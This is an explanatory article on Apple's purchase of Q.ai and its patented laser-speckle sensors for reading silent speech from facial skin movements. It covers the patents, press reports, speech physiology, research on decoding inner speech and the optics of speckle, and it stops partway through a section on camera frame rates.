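# Q.ai's silent-speech technology: reading speech and emotion from small movements of facial skin

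## What Apple bought and what the patent filings show

Q.ai is an Israeli startup that develops sensors and software for recovering speech from small movements of facial skin. Apple confirmed on 29 January 2026 that it had bought the company. In their patent filings, Q.ai's founders describe earphones and glasses that shine laser light on the wearer's cheek and work out words from the reflections. The devices would also recognize silent speech, in which a person forms words with the speech muscles but makes no audible sound. The founders say the same signal could also be used to identify the wearer, measure pulse and breathing rate, and infer emotion.

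According to Nellis's Reuters report, *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai* (2026), Apple said only that Q.ai had applied machine learning in new ways to help devices understand whispers and to improve sound in difficult surroundings. Apple disclosed no terms and did not say how it would use the technology. Johny Srouji, its senior vice president of hardware technologies, praised Q.ai's "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". The word "imaging" is the only hint of an optical sensor in these statements. Whispered speech also differs from silent speech, because a microphone can pick it up. There is a good case that Apple bought technology for reading soundless words, but that case depends on the patents and press reports, and Apple has not said so itself.

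### The company, its founders and the price

Q.ai's patents appear under its legal name, Q (Cue) Ltd. SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires AI startup Q.ai for reported $2B* (2026) dates the founding to 2022 and lists the founders as Aviad Maizels, the chief executive, and the computer scientists Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya. All three joined Apple with the rest of the staff, about 100 people.

Maizels had earlier founded PrimeSense, a maker of three-dimensional sensors that Apple bought in 2013. Nellis notes that the deal eventually helped Apple replace the iPhone's fingerprint sensor with facial recognition. Trea's *Yonatan Wexler*, a database listing of Wexler's patents, credits him on several inventions for OrCam Technologies, including hearing aids that recognise voices and methods for turning one speaker up and another down. Both founders had experience relevant to what Apple said it was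 buying, Maizels in putting optical sensors in consumer devices and Wexler from years of work on picking voices out of noise.

The exact price is not publicly known. A source familiar with the matter told Reuters that the deal valued Q.ai at about $1.6 billion. The *Financial Times* put the figure close to $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026), and the Israeli outlet Ynet reported "more than $1.5 billion". Neither Reuters nor the *Financial Times* is known to have explained the difference. 9to5Mac's *Apple's new acquisition could solve my biggest AI problem* uses the higher figure to call Q.ai Apple's second-largest purchase, after the headphone maker Beats, which cost $3 billion. The lower figure gives the same rank, since Apple's next largest known purchase, Intel's smartphone modem business, cost about $1 billion.

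There is little public information about what Apple got for its money besides people and patents. Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough* reports that Q.ai kept its product almost completely secret for three years and that its website offered little beyond the promise of "a new kind of quiet". Startupim's *Q (CUE)*, an entry in a database of startups, lists the product as in research and development and the money raised as $24.5 million. It also lists 201 to 500 employees, at least twice the number that the companies announced, so the funding figure may be unreliable too.

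Q.ai's job advertisements are more informative. SiliconANGLE found one for work on an electro-optical module for a "mass-production-ready device", and another for a device running its own version of Linux. The advertisements also mention models small enough to run on the device. A company that hires for mass production probably has a working prototype of some kind, but it is unclear how well the prototype works. Ynetnews wrote that the system can "perfectly separate" the user's speech from background noise, but gave no measurement to support this.

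The usual measurement for speech recognition is the word error rate. To compute it, one compares the recogniser's output with the words the person really said and counts three kinds of mistake: wrong words (*S*), missing words (*D*) and added words (*I*). The rate is their sum divided by the number of words said (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone says "remind me to call my sister at six this evening" and the device produces "remind me to call my mister at six evening", one of the ten words is wrong and another is missing, so the word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. Added words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. Neither Apple nor Q.ai is known to have published any word error rate for Q.ai's system.

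### What a patent filing proves

The patent filings are the fullest available account of the technology, but it is easy to read too much into them. In a patent application, the applicant asks a patent office for exclusive rights to an invention. The application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention, usually in many variants, and the claims are numbered statements of exactly what the applicant wants the law to protect. An examiner compares the claims with earlier publications and often rejects them, and the applicant then argues for them or narrows them. If the examiner accepts some version, the office grants a patent, and the owner can stop others from making, using or selling what the claims cover. The patent does not protect material that appears only in the specification.

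*Detection of Silent Speech* (Maizels, Barliya and colleagues, 2026), Q.ai's European patent, claims a device with a bracket that fits the ear and an optical head that sits near the face. The optical head shines laser light on the face and senses the speckle, the grainy pattern of light and dark that a laser produces on a rough surface such as skin. Circuitry then turns the signal into speech output. Later claims add details, for example that the bracket may be an ear clip or a spectacle frame and that the optical head may sit at least 5 mm from the skin. In the specification, the inventors mention that other researchers have used speckle to measure blood pulse pressure, but none of the fourteen claims covers pulse, emotion or the wearer's identity.

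A patent filing does not show that the device works, because examiners read documents and do not test prototypes. The applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to build it, but need not have built it. Q.ai's later applications define "may", a word they use constantly, to mean only that at least one version of the invention has the feature in question. A sentence saying that the system "may" determine an emotional state is therefore a very weak claim about any actual machine.

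A filing also doesn't show that anyone plans to sell the thing described. Companies patent ideas to keep rivals out, to have something to trade in a dispute, or because the idea came up during other work. Many applications also fail. Prosecution Insights' *Using Facial Micromovements to Verify Communications Authenticity* (2026) reproduces the record of an application that Q (Cue) filed in November 2023. The application describes using light reflected from the skin to check that a message comes from the person who seems to be speaking. The US examiner rejected it seven times in two years, most recently on 14 January 2026, about two weeks before Apple confirmed the purchase.

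In that last rejection, the examiner cited two earlier inventors. Bakish had described a laser microphone that measures vibrations of a speaker's facial skin and uses them to verify who is speaking. Holzrichter had described a laser sensor that picks up skin vibration before the sound leaves the mouth. The examiner held that combining the two would have been obvious to a skilled engineer. Q (Cue) could still amend its claims and try again. But the general idea of pointing a laser at a talking face predates Q.ai, and the company's patents protect particular ways of doing it.

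### The patent family from 2021 to 2026

The inventors filed a first provisional application in August 2021, before the company's reported founding. A provisional application secures a filing date but is not examined, and it lapses after a year unless a full application follows. The full European application was filed on 16 May 2022.

Five more provisional applications followed between July 2022 and February 2023, and an international application filed in July 2023 drew on all five. Its specification summarises more than two dozen separate inventions and ends with over 500 numbered clauses. The subjects include silent conversation between two wearers, noise suppression, login by facial movement, help for people with impaired speech, and detection of a viewer's reactions to a film or a chat. The specification uses the term "facial skin micromovements" for skin movements, down to micrometres,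 that the muscles cause and that an onlooker may be unable to see.

US law lets an applicant reuse a specification in later applications and attach new claims each time. This is why so many Q.ai patents read alike for hundreds of paragraphs and differ only in the claims at the end. The number of patents is therefore a poor measure of the number of inventions, and an even worse measure of the number of products.

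The first US grants came in early 2024. Trea lists one on 20 February, for determining speech with a sensor in a wearable housing, and two more within the next two weeks. One of these was *Facial movements wake up wearable*, by Maizels, Barliya and Wexler. By 18 March 2025, Q (Cue) had seventeen US patents that named Wexler as an inventor. Their titles include "Interpreting words prior to vocalization", "Using facial skin micromovements to identify a user" and "Wearable for suppressing sound other than a wearer's voice".

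Patent offices have granted two patents since the purchase. The European patent, EP 4381475 B1, was published on 13 May 2026, four years after the application. Opponents have nine months from that date to challenge it. On 24 November 2026, the US patent office granted US 12,810,865 to Apple itself, on an application filed on 5 May 2025.

The November patent concerns sending messages by silent speech. Nebula's patent-tracker entry, *Apple patents silent communication via facial muscle movements*, reproduces the first claim, in which the wearer of one device gestures toward a second device nearby. The first device uses the gesture to choose a wireless channel, reads words from the wearer's facial skin while the wearer makes no perceptible sound, and sends the words to the second device, which presents them. A person might point at a colleague's phone, mouth a sentence, and have it appear on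 the screen. The grant shows that Apple now owns at least part of the patent family and let this application proceed to grant. Nebula notes that a patent filing is not a product announcement.

### Which application Reuters described

Reuters reported in January 2026 on the filing that has attracted the most attention. It said Q.ai had "last year" applied to patent the use of facial skin micromovements to detect words "mouthed or spoken", identify a person, and assess emotions, heart rate, respiration rate and other indicators. Other outlets repeated the description and the date. SiliconANGLE, for instance, credits Reuters for both, so its article does not independently confirm the year.

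Reuters probably gave the wrong filing date. Its description closely matches the abstract of US 2025/0036734, *Interpreting Facial Skin Movements from Light Reflections* (Wexler, 2025). The abstract lists words "either silently spoken or vocally spoken", then the identification of the individual, emotional state, heart rate, respiration rate, and finally any other indicator. Reuters gave the same items in the same order. But Q (Cue) filed this application on 10 October 2024, and the patent office published it on 30 January 2025. Reuters most likely mistook the year of publication for the year of filing.

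One of the two other candidates is a sister application, US 2025/0036735, titled "Detecting and utilizing facial micromovements". Its title echoes the opening of the abstract Reuters seems to have used, so the two applications may well share that abstract. But the sister application cannot easily account for the 2025 date. Trea lists its publication date as also being 30 January 2025, so if it had been filed that year, the patent office would have had to publish it within a month of receiving it, compared with sixteen weeks for Wexler's application.

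The other candidate is the application behind the November 2026 patent. Q (Cue) filed it in 2025, so the year fits, but its abstract is about gestures and silent messages and doesn't mention emotion, heart rate or breathing.

The application Reuters described is probably US 2025/0036734 or its sister application, and probably dates from 2024. But Reuters gave no application number, and Q (Cue) may have filed another application in 2025 with the same abstract. Either way, the well-known list of abilities comes from an abstract, which summarises the disclosure and is not a patent claim or a test result.

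### Apple's products since the purchase

By early December 2026 Apple had announced no earphones, glasses or headset that read silent speech. The closest thing to a stated intention is Maizels's remark on the day of the deal that he was thrilled "to bring these experiences to people everywhere". He did not specify the experiences or the device.

Rumour is more plentiful, but much of it traces back to Bloomberg, and often to its reporter Mark Gurman, so a dozen articles may amount to a single source. The most detailed reports concern smart glasses. Gurman wrote on 15 November that Apple plans to unveil glasses without a display at its developer conference in June 2027 and start shipping them before the end of that year, according to Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). By his account, much of the hardware is largely final, but late software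 makes both dates uncertain. The main feature would be Siri, Apple's voice assistant, working through apps on a paired iPhone. Levytam (2026), in *Apple's Smart Glasses to Control iPhone Apps Through Siri AI*, gives booking rides and reservations as examples.

Glasses that depend on spoken requests would be much more useful if wearers could make those requests silently, since few people want to order a taxi aloud in a meeting. This is a reason to put Q.ai's sensor in the frames, but it doesn't show that Apple has done so.

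The second rumoured product is a pair of AirPods with cameras. McNeal's *Apple's camera-equipped AirPods could launch alongside the foldable iPhone* (2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that Apple had planned them for 2026 but now expects to launch them in late 2027, after trouble with its AI software. In August, references to the earbuds turned up in a test version of macOS, which gave the rumour firmer support. Free Press Journal's *Apple's Camera-Equipped AirPods May Not Launch Until 2027* (2026) describes two models with low-resolution cameras for "visual intelligence", Apple's term for answering questions about what a camera sees. These cameras have to face the wearer's surroundings, while Q.ai's sensor has to face the wearer's cheek. One earbud could hold both, but leaks about the cameras are not evidence that Apple plans to include the sensor. 9to5Mac linked Q.ai to camera AirPods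 and Apple glasses, but presented the link as an assumption.

There is even less information about headsets. AppleInsider's *Apple's smart glasses predicted for 2027, upgraded Apple Vision Pro 2028* (2026) reports a forecast of a new model in 2028.

Apple also has its own patent in this area. Apple World Today's *Future Apple Watches and AirPods may respond to a user's head motion* (2026) reported the grant in March. The patent covers wearables that detect silent gestures from deformations or vibrations of the skin of the head. They use self-mixing interferometry, in which light returning from the skin interferes with the light inside the laser that emitted it. So Apple was interested in using lasers to read the skin independently of Q.ai, and a future product could use either method or neither.

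Apple's purchase of PrimeSense is a rough guide to how long it takes to turn such an acquisition into a product. Apple bought the company in 2013 and sold its first iPhone with Face ID in 2017, although PrimeSense's sensor had by then been on the market for years in Microsoft's Kinect.

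## Spoken, whispered, mouthed and inner speech

Apple's statement about Q.ai mentioned whispers, Q.ai's patents concern words formed without sound, and some press reports even mentioned thoughts. A sensor on the cheek would get a strong signal from some of these and perhaps none from others, because each uses a different part of the speech system.

In ordinary speech, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds, two folds of tissue in the larynx, vibrate. This vibration is the sound source, and the mouth and nasal cavity shape it into particular sounds, as Gonzalez-Lopez, Gomez-Alanis and colleagues explain in *Silent Speech Interfaces for Speech Restoration* (2020). The tongue, lips and jaw do most of the shaping, and the velum, the soft part of the palate, opens or closes the passage to the nose. Voiceless consonants, such as "t" and "s", use breath without the vibration that produces their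 voiced partners, "d" and "z".

Whispered speech keeps the breath and mouth movements of ordinary speech, but the vocal cords don't vibrate. Mouthed speech has no audible breath, though the lips and jaw still move normally and visibly. In subvocal speech, the person still forms the words, but with muscle activity so slight that an onlooker may see nothing. Inner speech is words a person thinks without intending to say them. Silent speech includes mouthed and subvocal speech but not inner speech.

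| Kind of speech | Breath | Vocal folds | Lips, jaw and tongue | What could reach the skin of the cheek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken aloud | Drives the sound | Vibrate for voiced sounds | Move fully | Movement, plus vibration from the voice |
| Whispered | Drives the sound | Do not vibrate | Move fully | Movement without the voice's vibration |
| Mouthed | Makes no audible sound | Do not vibrate | Move fully | Movement only |
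| Subvocal | Makes no audible sound | Do not vibrate | Barely move | Very small movements, if any |
| Inner | Ordinary breathing | Do not vibrate | No intended movement | Possibly nothing |

The border between subvocal and inner speech is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what the person is trying to do. MIT's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface* describes AlterEgo, a device that uses electrodes on the skin to detect "internal articulation" of words, without movement that another person could detect. Its users deliberately articulate, so this is subvocal speech, although journalists often describe it as talking inside one's head. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that even laboratory experiments on covert speech can include some mouthing, so researchers need to monitor the muscles separately.

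### Words that look alike on the face

Even when a person mouths every word clearly, the face shows only part of what distinguishes one word from another. For example, an English speaker begins both "town" and "down" by pressing the tip of the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth and then releasing it. The vocal folds start vibrating at about the moment of release in "down" and a little later, after a puff of breath, in "town". The lips and jaw move in much the same way for both. When someone mouths the words, the vocal folds do not vibrate, so the main difference is gone and no sensor could recover it.

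"Pat" and "bat" differ in the same way, except that the lips make the closure. Air pressure behind the closed lips usually rises higher for "p" than for "b". In spoken or whispered speech, this could push the cheeks out slightly, which a very sensitive sensor might detect. A person who mouths the words without pushing out any air loses that clue too. "Mat" is also hard to tell from "bat", because the lips close the same way for both and the difference is in the velum, which nobody can see.

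Speakers form the "t" in "tea" with the tip of the tongue and the "k" in "key" with the back, while the lips take nearly the same shape. This difference remains in mouthed speech, but it is inside the mouth, so a cheek sensor could detect it only if the tongue's movement also pulled on the jaw or the surrounding tissue enough to shift the skin.

Mouthed words that look alike, such as "bead" and "beat", can sometimes be told apart by timing. English speakers hold the vowel longer in "bead", and if they also do this when mouthing, the recogniser can use the difference. Otherwise it has to rely on context, as a lip-reader does. For example, "town" is much more likely than "down" after "we drove into".

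### Could the device read thoughts?

Ynetnews wrote that the technology would let people operate Apple's devices with lip movements alone, "and possibly even through thought". Privacy Guides' *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input* (2026) makes a narrower claim, based on the patent, that the device can work out silent words as long as the user mouths them.

The patents fall between the two, though closer to the second. The method claim in *EP 4381475 B1*, Q.ai's European patent, concerns skin movement in response to words "articulated by the subject without vocalization". The US patent on waking up a wearable, by Maizels and colleagues, refers to "minute movements manifest in cheek skin". These could come from subvocal speech, so the user may not need to mouth words visibly. Both claims still require the skin to move.

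For such a device to read thoughts, four things would have to be true:

1. Thinking words activates the speech muscles.
2. The activation moves the skin.
3. A sensor can measure that movement among all the other things that move a face.
4. The movement differs enough from word to word to identify the words.

Researchers have argued for almost a century about whether inner speech activates the speech muscles. On the motor simulation view, people produce inner speech much as they produce speech aloud but suppress the last stage incompletely, so some muscle activity remains. On the abstraction view, inner speech consists of abstract representations of language and does not involve the speech muscles.

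In *Can we decode phonetic features in inner speech using surface electromyography?*, Nalborczyk, Grandchamp and colleagues (2020) tested the two views on 25 French-speaking students. They used electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles, with sensors on the lower lip, cheek, forehead and forearm. The students read invented words such as "mumu" and "gigi", then said them aloud, or inwardly while keeping still. During inner speech, lip activity rose about 1.2 standard deviations above a relaxed baseline, compared with 11.6 when they spoke aloud. However, lip activity rose almost as much when the students only listened to the words, and forehead activity rose as well, so the increase may have had little to do with speech and may not support motor simulation.

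The cheek result matters more for Q.ai, because its specification singles out the skin near the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corner of the mouth, and the neighbouring risorius as a stronger indicator of communication than other areas of the face. The researchers measured the zygomaticus major and found no rise in its activity during inner speech. If that holds, a sensor aimed there has little to detect while a person thinks.

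The same experiment's results are discouraging for the fourth step, inner speech. The invented words came in two classes, one made with rounded lips and the other with spread lips. A classifier identified the class from a student's muscle signals 85% of the time for speech aloud and 47% of the time for inner speech, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the 25 students seemed to be exceptions, with visibly different signals for the two classes.

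*Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* (Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti, 2025) provides contrary evidence. In the study, 15 people imagined pronouncing the syllables "fo" and "gi" over five days. The researchers told them to avoid any movement and recorded muscle signals from the cheek and lips as a check. A classifier using only those signals told the syllables apart better than chance on average, although results varied greatly from person to person.

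The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Bhadra and colleagues asked participants to concentrate on how pronouncing the syllable would feel, and to repeat it for up to five seconds at a time. The students in the earlier experiment had one second per word and no such instruction. According to *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, magnetic pulses applied to the brain evoke larger responses in the lips when people imagine speaking than when they imagine hearing speech. So imagining the act of speaking probably involves the muscles in some people, and there may be more muscle activity to measure when the task is closer to subvocal speech. An idle thought would be much harder to detect than a syllable repeated on request.

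There is less evidence on the second step, because EMG measures electricity and a muscle can be electrically active without visibly moving the skin. Lee, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Simultaneous Acquisition of Real-Time MRI Video*, filmed the inside of one man's vocal tract at 99 frames a second while he imagined saying invented words. They had told him not to move, but the film shows small movements, including movement of the velum when he imagined "ama". This supports the idea that inner speech can produce real movement. However, they filmed only one man, and the velum is at the back of the mouth, far from the skin of the cheek.

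As for the third step, laser methods can detect extremely small movements, but a face is rarely still. Nalborczyk and colleagues discarded about 18% of their trials for reasons such as coughs, stray muscle activity and badly timed answers, even though their participants were sitting in a laboratory. On a wearer walking down the street, footsteps, wind and changes of expression would also move the skin.

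Brain implants can decode inner speech, though not equally well for everyone. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an implant that decoded imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In the motor cortex, which controls movement, inner speech appeared as a scaled-down version of attempted speech. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two people with implants internally spoke words from a set of eight. The decoder identified the word 79% of the time for one of them and 23% for the other, where guessing would give 12.5%. These implants record neurons directly, before the brain suppresses any of the signal, whereas a cheek sensor could detect only what reaches the muscles. With practice, some wearers might learn to control such a sensor by barely forming words, but the muscle research gives little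 reason to think it could follow their thoughts.

### A laser that told an inner "yes" from an inner "no"

One experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Remote optical decoding of inner speech in Broca's area*, Segal, Bar and colleagues (2026) used laser speckle, the physical effect used in Q.ai's patents, to distinguish between two words that 10 healthy volunteers silently repeated. They shone a green laser from about 20 cm away onto the scalp over Broca's area, a brain region involved in planning speech, and recorded the reflected pattern with a camera at 1,000 frames a second.

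In each 20-second clip of the main recordings, a volunteer silently repeated either "yes" or "no". The researchers trained a model on clips of nine people, then adjusted it to the tenth person using one minute of recordings for each word and tested it on that person's later clips. It identified the word correctly about 96% of the time from 40 milliseconds of video, and about 98% of the time from a full second. With only 20 seconds of recordings for each word from the new person, accuracy from a full second of video fell to 88%.

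The proposed explanation is that activity in Broca's area changes the local blood flow, which makes the brain tissue pulse slightly, and the pulsation reaches the scalp as a minute movement. This does not involve the speech muscles, and an earphone aimed at the cheek would miss the skin over this region. The researchers also recorded from the jaw area in three people and found no consistent difference between "yes" and "no". That is a very small test, but the result is unfavourable for Q.ai because the jaw is much closer to the skin it wants to read.

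It is also doubtful that the signal came from Broca's area. To rule out other sources, the researchers applied classifiers trained on recordings from that area to recordings from the forehead. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one word above a random example of the other. A useless signal scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The forehead recordings averaged 0.29, and the researchers took this below-chance score as support for a signal from the cortex.

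But a score near 0 means that the classifier separates the two words almost perfectly and swaps the labels. Six of the ten volunteers had forehead scores of 0.10 or less, and another scored 1. So in most of the volunteers, the forehead recordings of "yes" and "no" differed systematically. The cause might have been a small facial movement, or a gradual change in posture or equipment if the clips of each word were recorded close together.

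In one session, a volunteer reported moving the tongue, and accuracy at the forehead reached 95.5%, the same as over Broca's area. When the volunteer repeated the session with a still face, accuracy dropped to 50%, but the AUC for that recording was 0, so the signals for the two words still differed. The tongue result is mildly encouraging for Q.ai because it suggests that hidden tongue movements can reach skin well away from the mouth.

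Saying "yes" takes several times longer than the 40-millisecond windows, and blood flow responds to brain activity over seconds, so the classifier can hardly have followed the word as it unfolded. It probably recognised some steady condition that lasted through the clip. That might be enough for a patient who needs to answer yes or no, but reading a sentence would require much more. The volunteers had their heads supported and their hair pinned back. Only one returned for a test a month later, when accuracy was 87% after a brief readjustment. Segal and colleagues call the work a feasibility demonstration and report that they have since extended the method to four words in 15 people.

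### Detecting speech before the sound

Speech muscles become active before a person makes any sound. To say "pen", a person first closes the lips, and the muscles that close them become active even earlier. This activity just before the sound is called prevocalisation. Unlike inner speech, it normally leads to real speech, so it should produce ordinary skin movements.

Patent Leaderboard lists two Q.ai patents titled "Interpreting words prior to vocalization", granted in October and November 2024, and one titled "Initiating an action based on a detected intention to speak", granted on 24 June 2025. The shared specification describes a translator that starts translating a word before the wearer has said it aloud. The head start would be short, but even a fraction of a second helps in conversation.

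Describing the signal as "intention" overstates what it can show. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports that a slow brain wave associated with preparing to move appeared both before people spoke a sound aloud and before they produced one inwardly. If the brain prepares in a similar way for both, preparation alone doesn't show that a person means to be heard. Testing an intention detector is also difficult, because recordings of conversation show when people spoke but rarely when they meant to speak and didn't.

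Q.ai's specification also describes an intensity threshold. When the wearer makes no perceptible sound, the device measures the strength of the facial movements and interprets them only if they exceed a set level. This would save power and might keep the device from treating every twitch as speech.

Chewing moves the jaw and cheeks far more than subvocal speech does, so any movement threshold low enough to admit a subvocal command would also admit chewing. The device would have to recognise the rhythm of chewing and reject it, but someone who mouths a request while eating would produce both movements at once.

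The device could also mistake silent reading for a command. Most readers would probably move too little to trigger it, since inner speech barely registers even with electrodes attached to the face. But Nalborczyk and colleagues note that muscle activity during inner speech tends to rise with the difficulty of the task, and that some people show more of it than others. A person struggling through a contract might produce as much movement as another person giving a deliberate subvocal command. With a single threshold for everyone, the device would then either miss some commands or mistake some reading for commands, so it would probably need to adjust to each wearer.

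The hardest case is a remark that someone decides not to make. A man in a meeting parts his lips and sets his tongue for the first word, then stops. Until then, his face has moved just as it would have if he had spoken, and the movement may be well above the threshold. Nalborczyk, Debarnot and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Motor Inhibition During Covert Speech Production*, suggest that covert speech is also speech that the brain has inhibited. If so, the main difference between his unspoken remark and a private thought is that he stopped the remark later.

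A device that waited for sound could discard the movement when none came. One built to act before the sound might already have started translating the remark, and one built for silent messages has no sound to wait for. The wake-up patent describes a trigger that switches the device into a high-power mode, where it deciphers silent speech. If the trigger were a deliberate gesture, the man would be protected until he made it. Once the device was awake, it would need another sign that he wanted the words sent, such as a second gesture after he had seen them.

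## Measuring skin movement with laser light

During subvocal speech, the skin of the cheek may move by only a few micrometres, too little for an ordinary camera to follow easily. Q.ai's patents describe shining a laser on the cheek and recording the speckle, which changes much more visibly than the skin does.

### How a speckle pattern forms

Light is a wave. *Spatially Multiplexed Speckle on 1D Sensors for High-Speed 2D Sensing Applications* defines coherent light as light whose waves have a consistent frequency and stay in step with one another across space and time. Lasers emit coherent light, unlike the sun and household lamps.

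Skin is rough compared with the wavelength of light, which is about a thousandth of a millimetre. When a laser lights a small spot on the cheek, the light reflected from each tiny bump travels a slightly different distance to any point in front of the face. At some points the crests of the light waves arrive together and produce a bright grain, while at others crests meet troughs and the point stays dark.

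The average width of a grain depends on the wavelength (*λ*), the distance from the skin (*z*) and the width of the lit spot (*D*):

speckle size ≈ *λz* / *D*

*Remote photoacoustic sensing using speckle-analysis* (Lengenfelder, Mehari and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with green light of 532 nanometres, a spot 0.3 mm wide and a distance of 2 cm. The speckle grains are then about 35 micrometres wide, roughly half the width of a human hair.

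When the skin tilts, the pattern moves sideways, much as a patch of sunlight reflected from a watch slides along a wall when the wearer turns a wrist. For a small tilt *θ*, measured in radians:

pattern shift ≈ 2*θz*

The factor of 2 appears because tilting the skin changes the light's path both on the way in and on the way out. This factor follows from the equations in *A Speech Enhancement Algorithm for Speech Reconstruction Based on Laser Speckle Images*. *The 20k Samples-Per-Second Real Time Detection of Acoustic Vibration* (Wu and Haruyama, 2021) leaves it out, which would halve the calculated shift. Including it gives the better approximation when the laser and the camera both face the skin nearly head-on.

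Suppose an earphone's sensor sits 1 cm from the cheek, and its laser has a wavelength of 0.9 micrometres, which is within the range given in Q.ai's filings, and makes a spot 0.15 mm wide. Each speckle grain is then 0.9 micrometres × 10 mm / 0.15 mm, or 60 micrometres, across. Now suppose a muscle raises one side of a 1 cm patch of cheek 10 micrometres above the other. The patch tilts by 0.001 radians, about a seventeenth of a degree, and the speckle pattern shifts by 2 × 0.001 × 10 mm, or 20 micrometres. This shift is a third of a grain and several pixels on a typical image sensor. A lens would change the scale of both the grains and the shift.

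Dividing the second formula by the first gives the shift in grains, 2*θD*/*λ*. The pattern moves by one grain when one edge of the lit spot rises half a wavelength (0.45 micrometres in this example) above the other. The method is so sensitive because it measures the skin's movement against the wavelength of light. The distance cancels out of the formula, so the method also works at very different distances if enough light comes back.

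Skin can also slide sideways or move towards the camera. Researchers who want to measure tilt usually defocus the camera, so that it records the pattern some way from the surface. According to *Event2Audio* (2025), tilt then accounts for most of the shift, and if the spot is small, the whole pattern moves together. *Remote Photoacoustic Sensing Using Single Speckle Analysis* gives a minimum distance, *D*²/4*λ*, beyond which the shift depends only on tilt and distance. In the example this is about 6 mm, so a sensor at 1 cm is far enough away. With a spot 0.5 mm wide it would be about 7 cm, so an earphone would be much too close.

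Large movements cause a different problem, because the pattern keeps its shape only while the laser lights the same patch of skin. If the cheek slides by the width of the spot, the laser lights a new set of bumps and produces an unrelated pattern. Mouthing words distinctly could easily move the cheek that far, so the software has to handle patterns that change completely as well as patterns that shift. Some of the light also enters the skin and scatters off moving blood, which makes the pattern flicker a little even on a still face.

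### The sensor beside the cheek

In the wake-up patent by Maizels and colleagues, a short arm extends from an ear clip and holds the optical sensing head near the face, where some headsets have a microphone. In Q.ai's later filings, an infrared laser diode inside the sensing head produces a single beam, and a grating, a small plate with a very fine pattern, splits it into many. Each beam makes a spot on the cheek, and an image sensor behind a lens records all the spots at once.

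One claim in the European patent, also by Maizels and colleagues, requires the spots to extend over a field of view at least 60 degrees wide and an area of at least 1 square centimetre. A 60-degree cone pointing straight at the cheek covers about that area from 1 cm away. At the patent's minimum distance of 5 mm, it would cover only about a quarter as much, so the sensor would need a much wider view to meet the claim.

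The wake-up patent also describes a version that fits inside the stem of wireless earphones "such as AirPods", with a sensor that is slightly further from the skin and has a narrower field of view. This version would be easier to sell than a device with an arm across the cheek, but its sensor has to point along the face at a shallow angle. According to the later filings, skin is rough enough to send speckle back at such angles. This is plausible, but the filings don't include measurements of how much signal is left.

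The patents mostly target muscles around the mouth. Besides the zygomaticus and risorius, these include the orbicularis oris, which circles the lips, and the buccinator, deep in the cheek. The patents also list the genioglossus, a large muscle of the tongue. The sensor's light doesn't reach the tongue, so the device would have to detect the tongue's pull on the surrounding tissue.

In the later filings, the skin movements may be smaller than 1,000, 100 or 10 micrometres. These upper limits are written to cover as many devices as possible and are not measurements of how far a cheek moves during speech. The detector measures changes of 5 to 500 micrometres in one version and less than one micrometre in another.

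A version built into glasses adds EMG electrodes, which touch the skin at the nose and temples. The software combines their readings with the optical signal. Electrodes could help when the muscles are active but the skin hardly moves. However, they have to stay in contact with the face, which the optical sensor was meant to avoid.

Other laboratories have built parts of this arrangement. *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* (2025) describes measuring the vibrations of containers with a laser that projects a grid of points and a single defocused camera that records the speckle from all of them. *Analysis of swallowing in infants and adults using speckle pattern analysis* uses speckle to study swallowing at the human neck. Swallowing uses muscles but not the voice, so it is closer to silent speech than container vibration is. But a swallow moves the neck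 far more than a subvocal word is likely to move the cheek.

### From a picture to a signal

The wake-up patent explains how software reduces each camera frame of about 1.5 million pixels to a few numbers. Maizels and colleagues found that an exposure of about 1/4,000 of a second worked in daylight with a green laser. The exposure is so short that the skin looks almost black and only the laser spots are visible.

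The software then goes through a list of places on the face, such as the high cheek, the middle of the jaw and the chin. For each one, it finds the laser spot and crops the picture around it, leaving about 18,000 pixels. It treats pixels below a brightness threshold as black to remove noise. It then keeps only the centre of the spot, out to a third of its radius, which is a ninth of the area, or about 2,000 pixels. Finally, it averages the brightness of these pixels to get a single number.

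Each new frame gives another number for the same place, and the series forms a signal over time. Six places give six signals, which a neural network later turns into words. At 200 frames a second, the camera would record 300 million pixel values every second, while each place on the face would yield only 200 numbers. The patent suggests computing these numbers on or next to the camera chip, so that the device doesn't use power moving whole images.

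The patent lists the places in order of usefulness. For any number of places the software uses, choosing that many from the top of the list is supposed to give the lowest word error rate. The developers almost certainly measured word error rates to produce this order, but the patent does not report any.

Averaging the brightness seems a crude way to use such a sensitive pattern. The average does not directly show which way the pattern moved. If the cropped circle contains many grains, those entering on one side mostly offset those leaving on the other. As a rule of thumb, the average varies by a fraction equal to one over the square root of the number of grains, or about 20% for 25 grains and 5% for 400.

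Most attempts to recover sound from speckle measure the shift directly, by finding how far one frame has to slide to match the next. *A Speech Enhancement Algorithm for Speech Reconstruction Based on Laser Speckle Images* cites a comparison of six methods in which this kind of matching was among the best, and describes a method based on brightness as fast but inaccurate. The patent may use brightness somewhat differently, and it gives the average only as an example. A calculation that needs less computing power also suits a small earphone. But if Q.ai's system can tell apart very slight movements, it probably uses something better than a plain average or benefits greatly from combining many spots.

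### What 100 to 200 frames a second can capture

The device uses two frame rates to save power. In idle mode, it takes about 20 frames a second and checks for a trigger, such as a slightly open mouth or a preset tongue movement. When it detects one, it switches to an active mode of 100 to 200 frames a second. The user can also wake it with a button.

A camera needs at least two frames per cycle to capture a repeating movement, so the highest frequency it can record faithfully is half its frame rate. This is called the Nyquist limit. In active mode, it is 50 to 100 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz).

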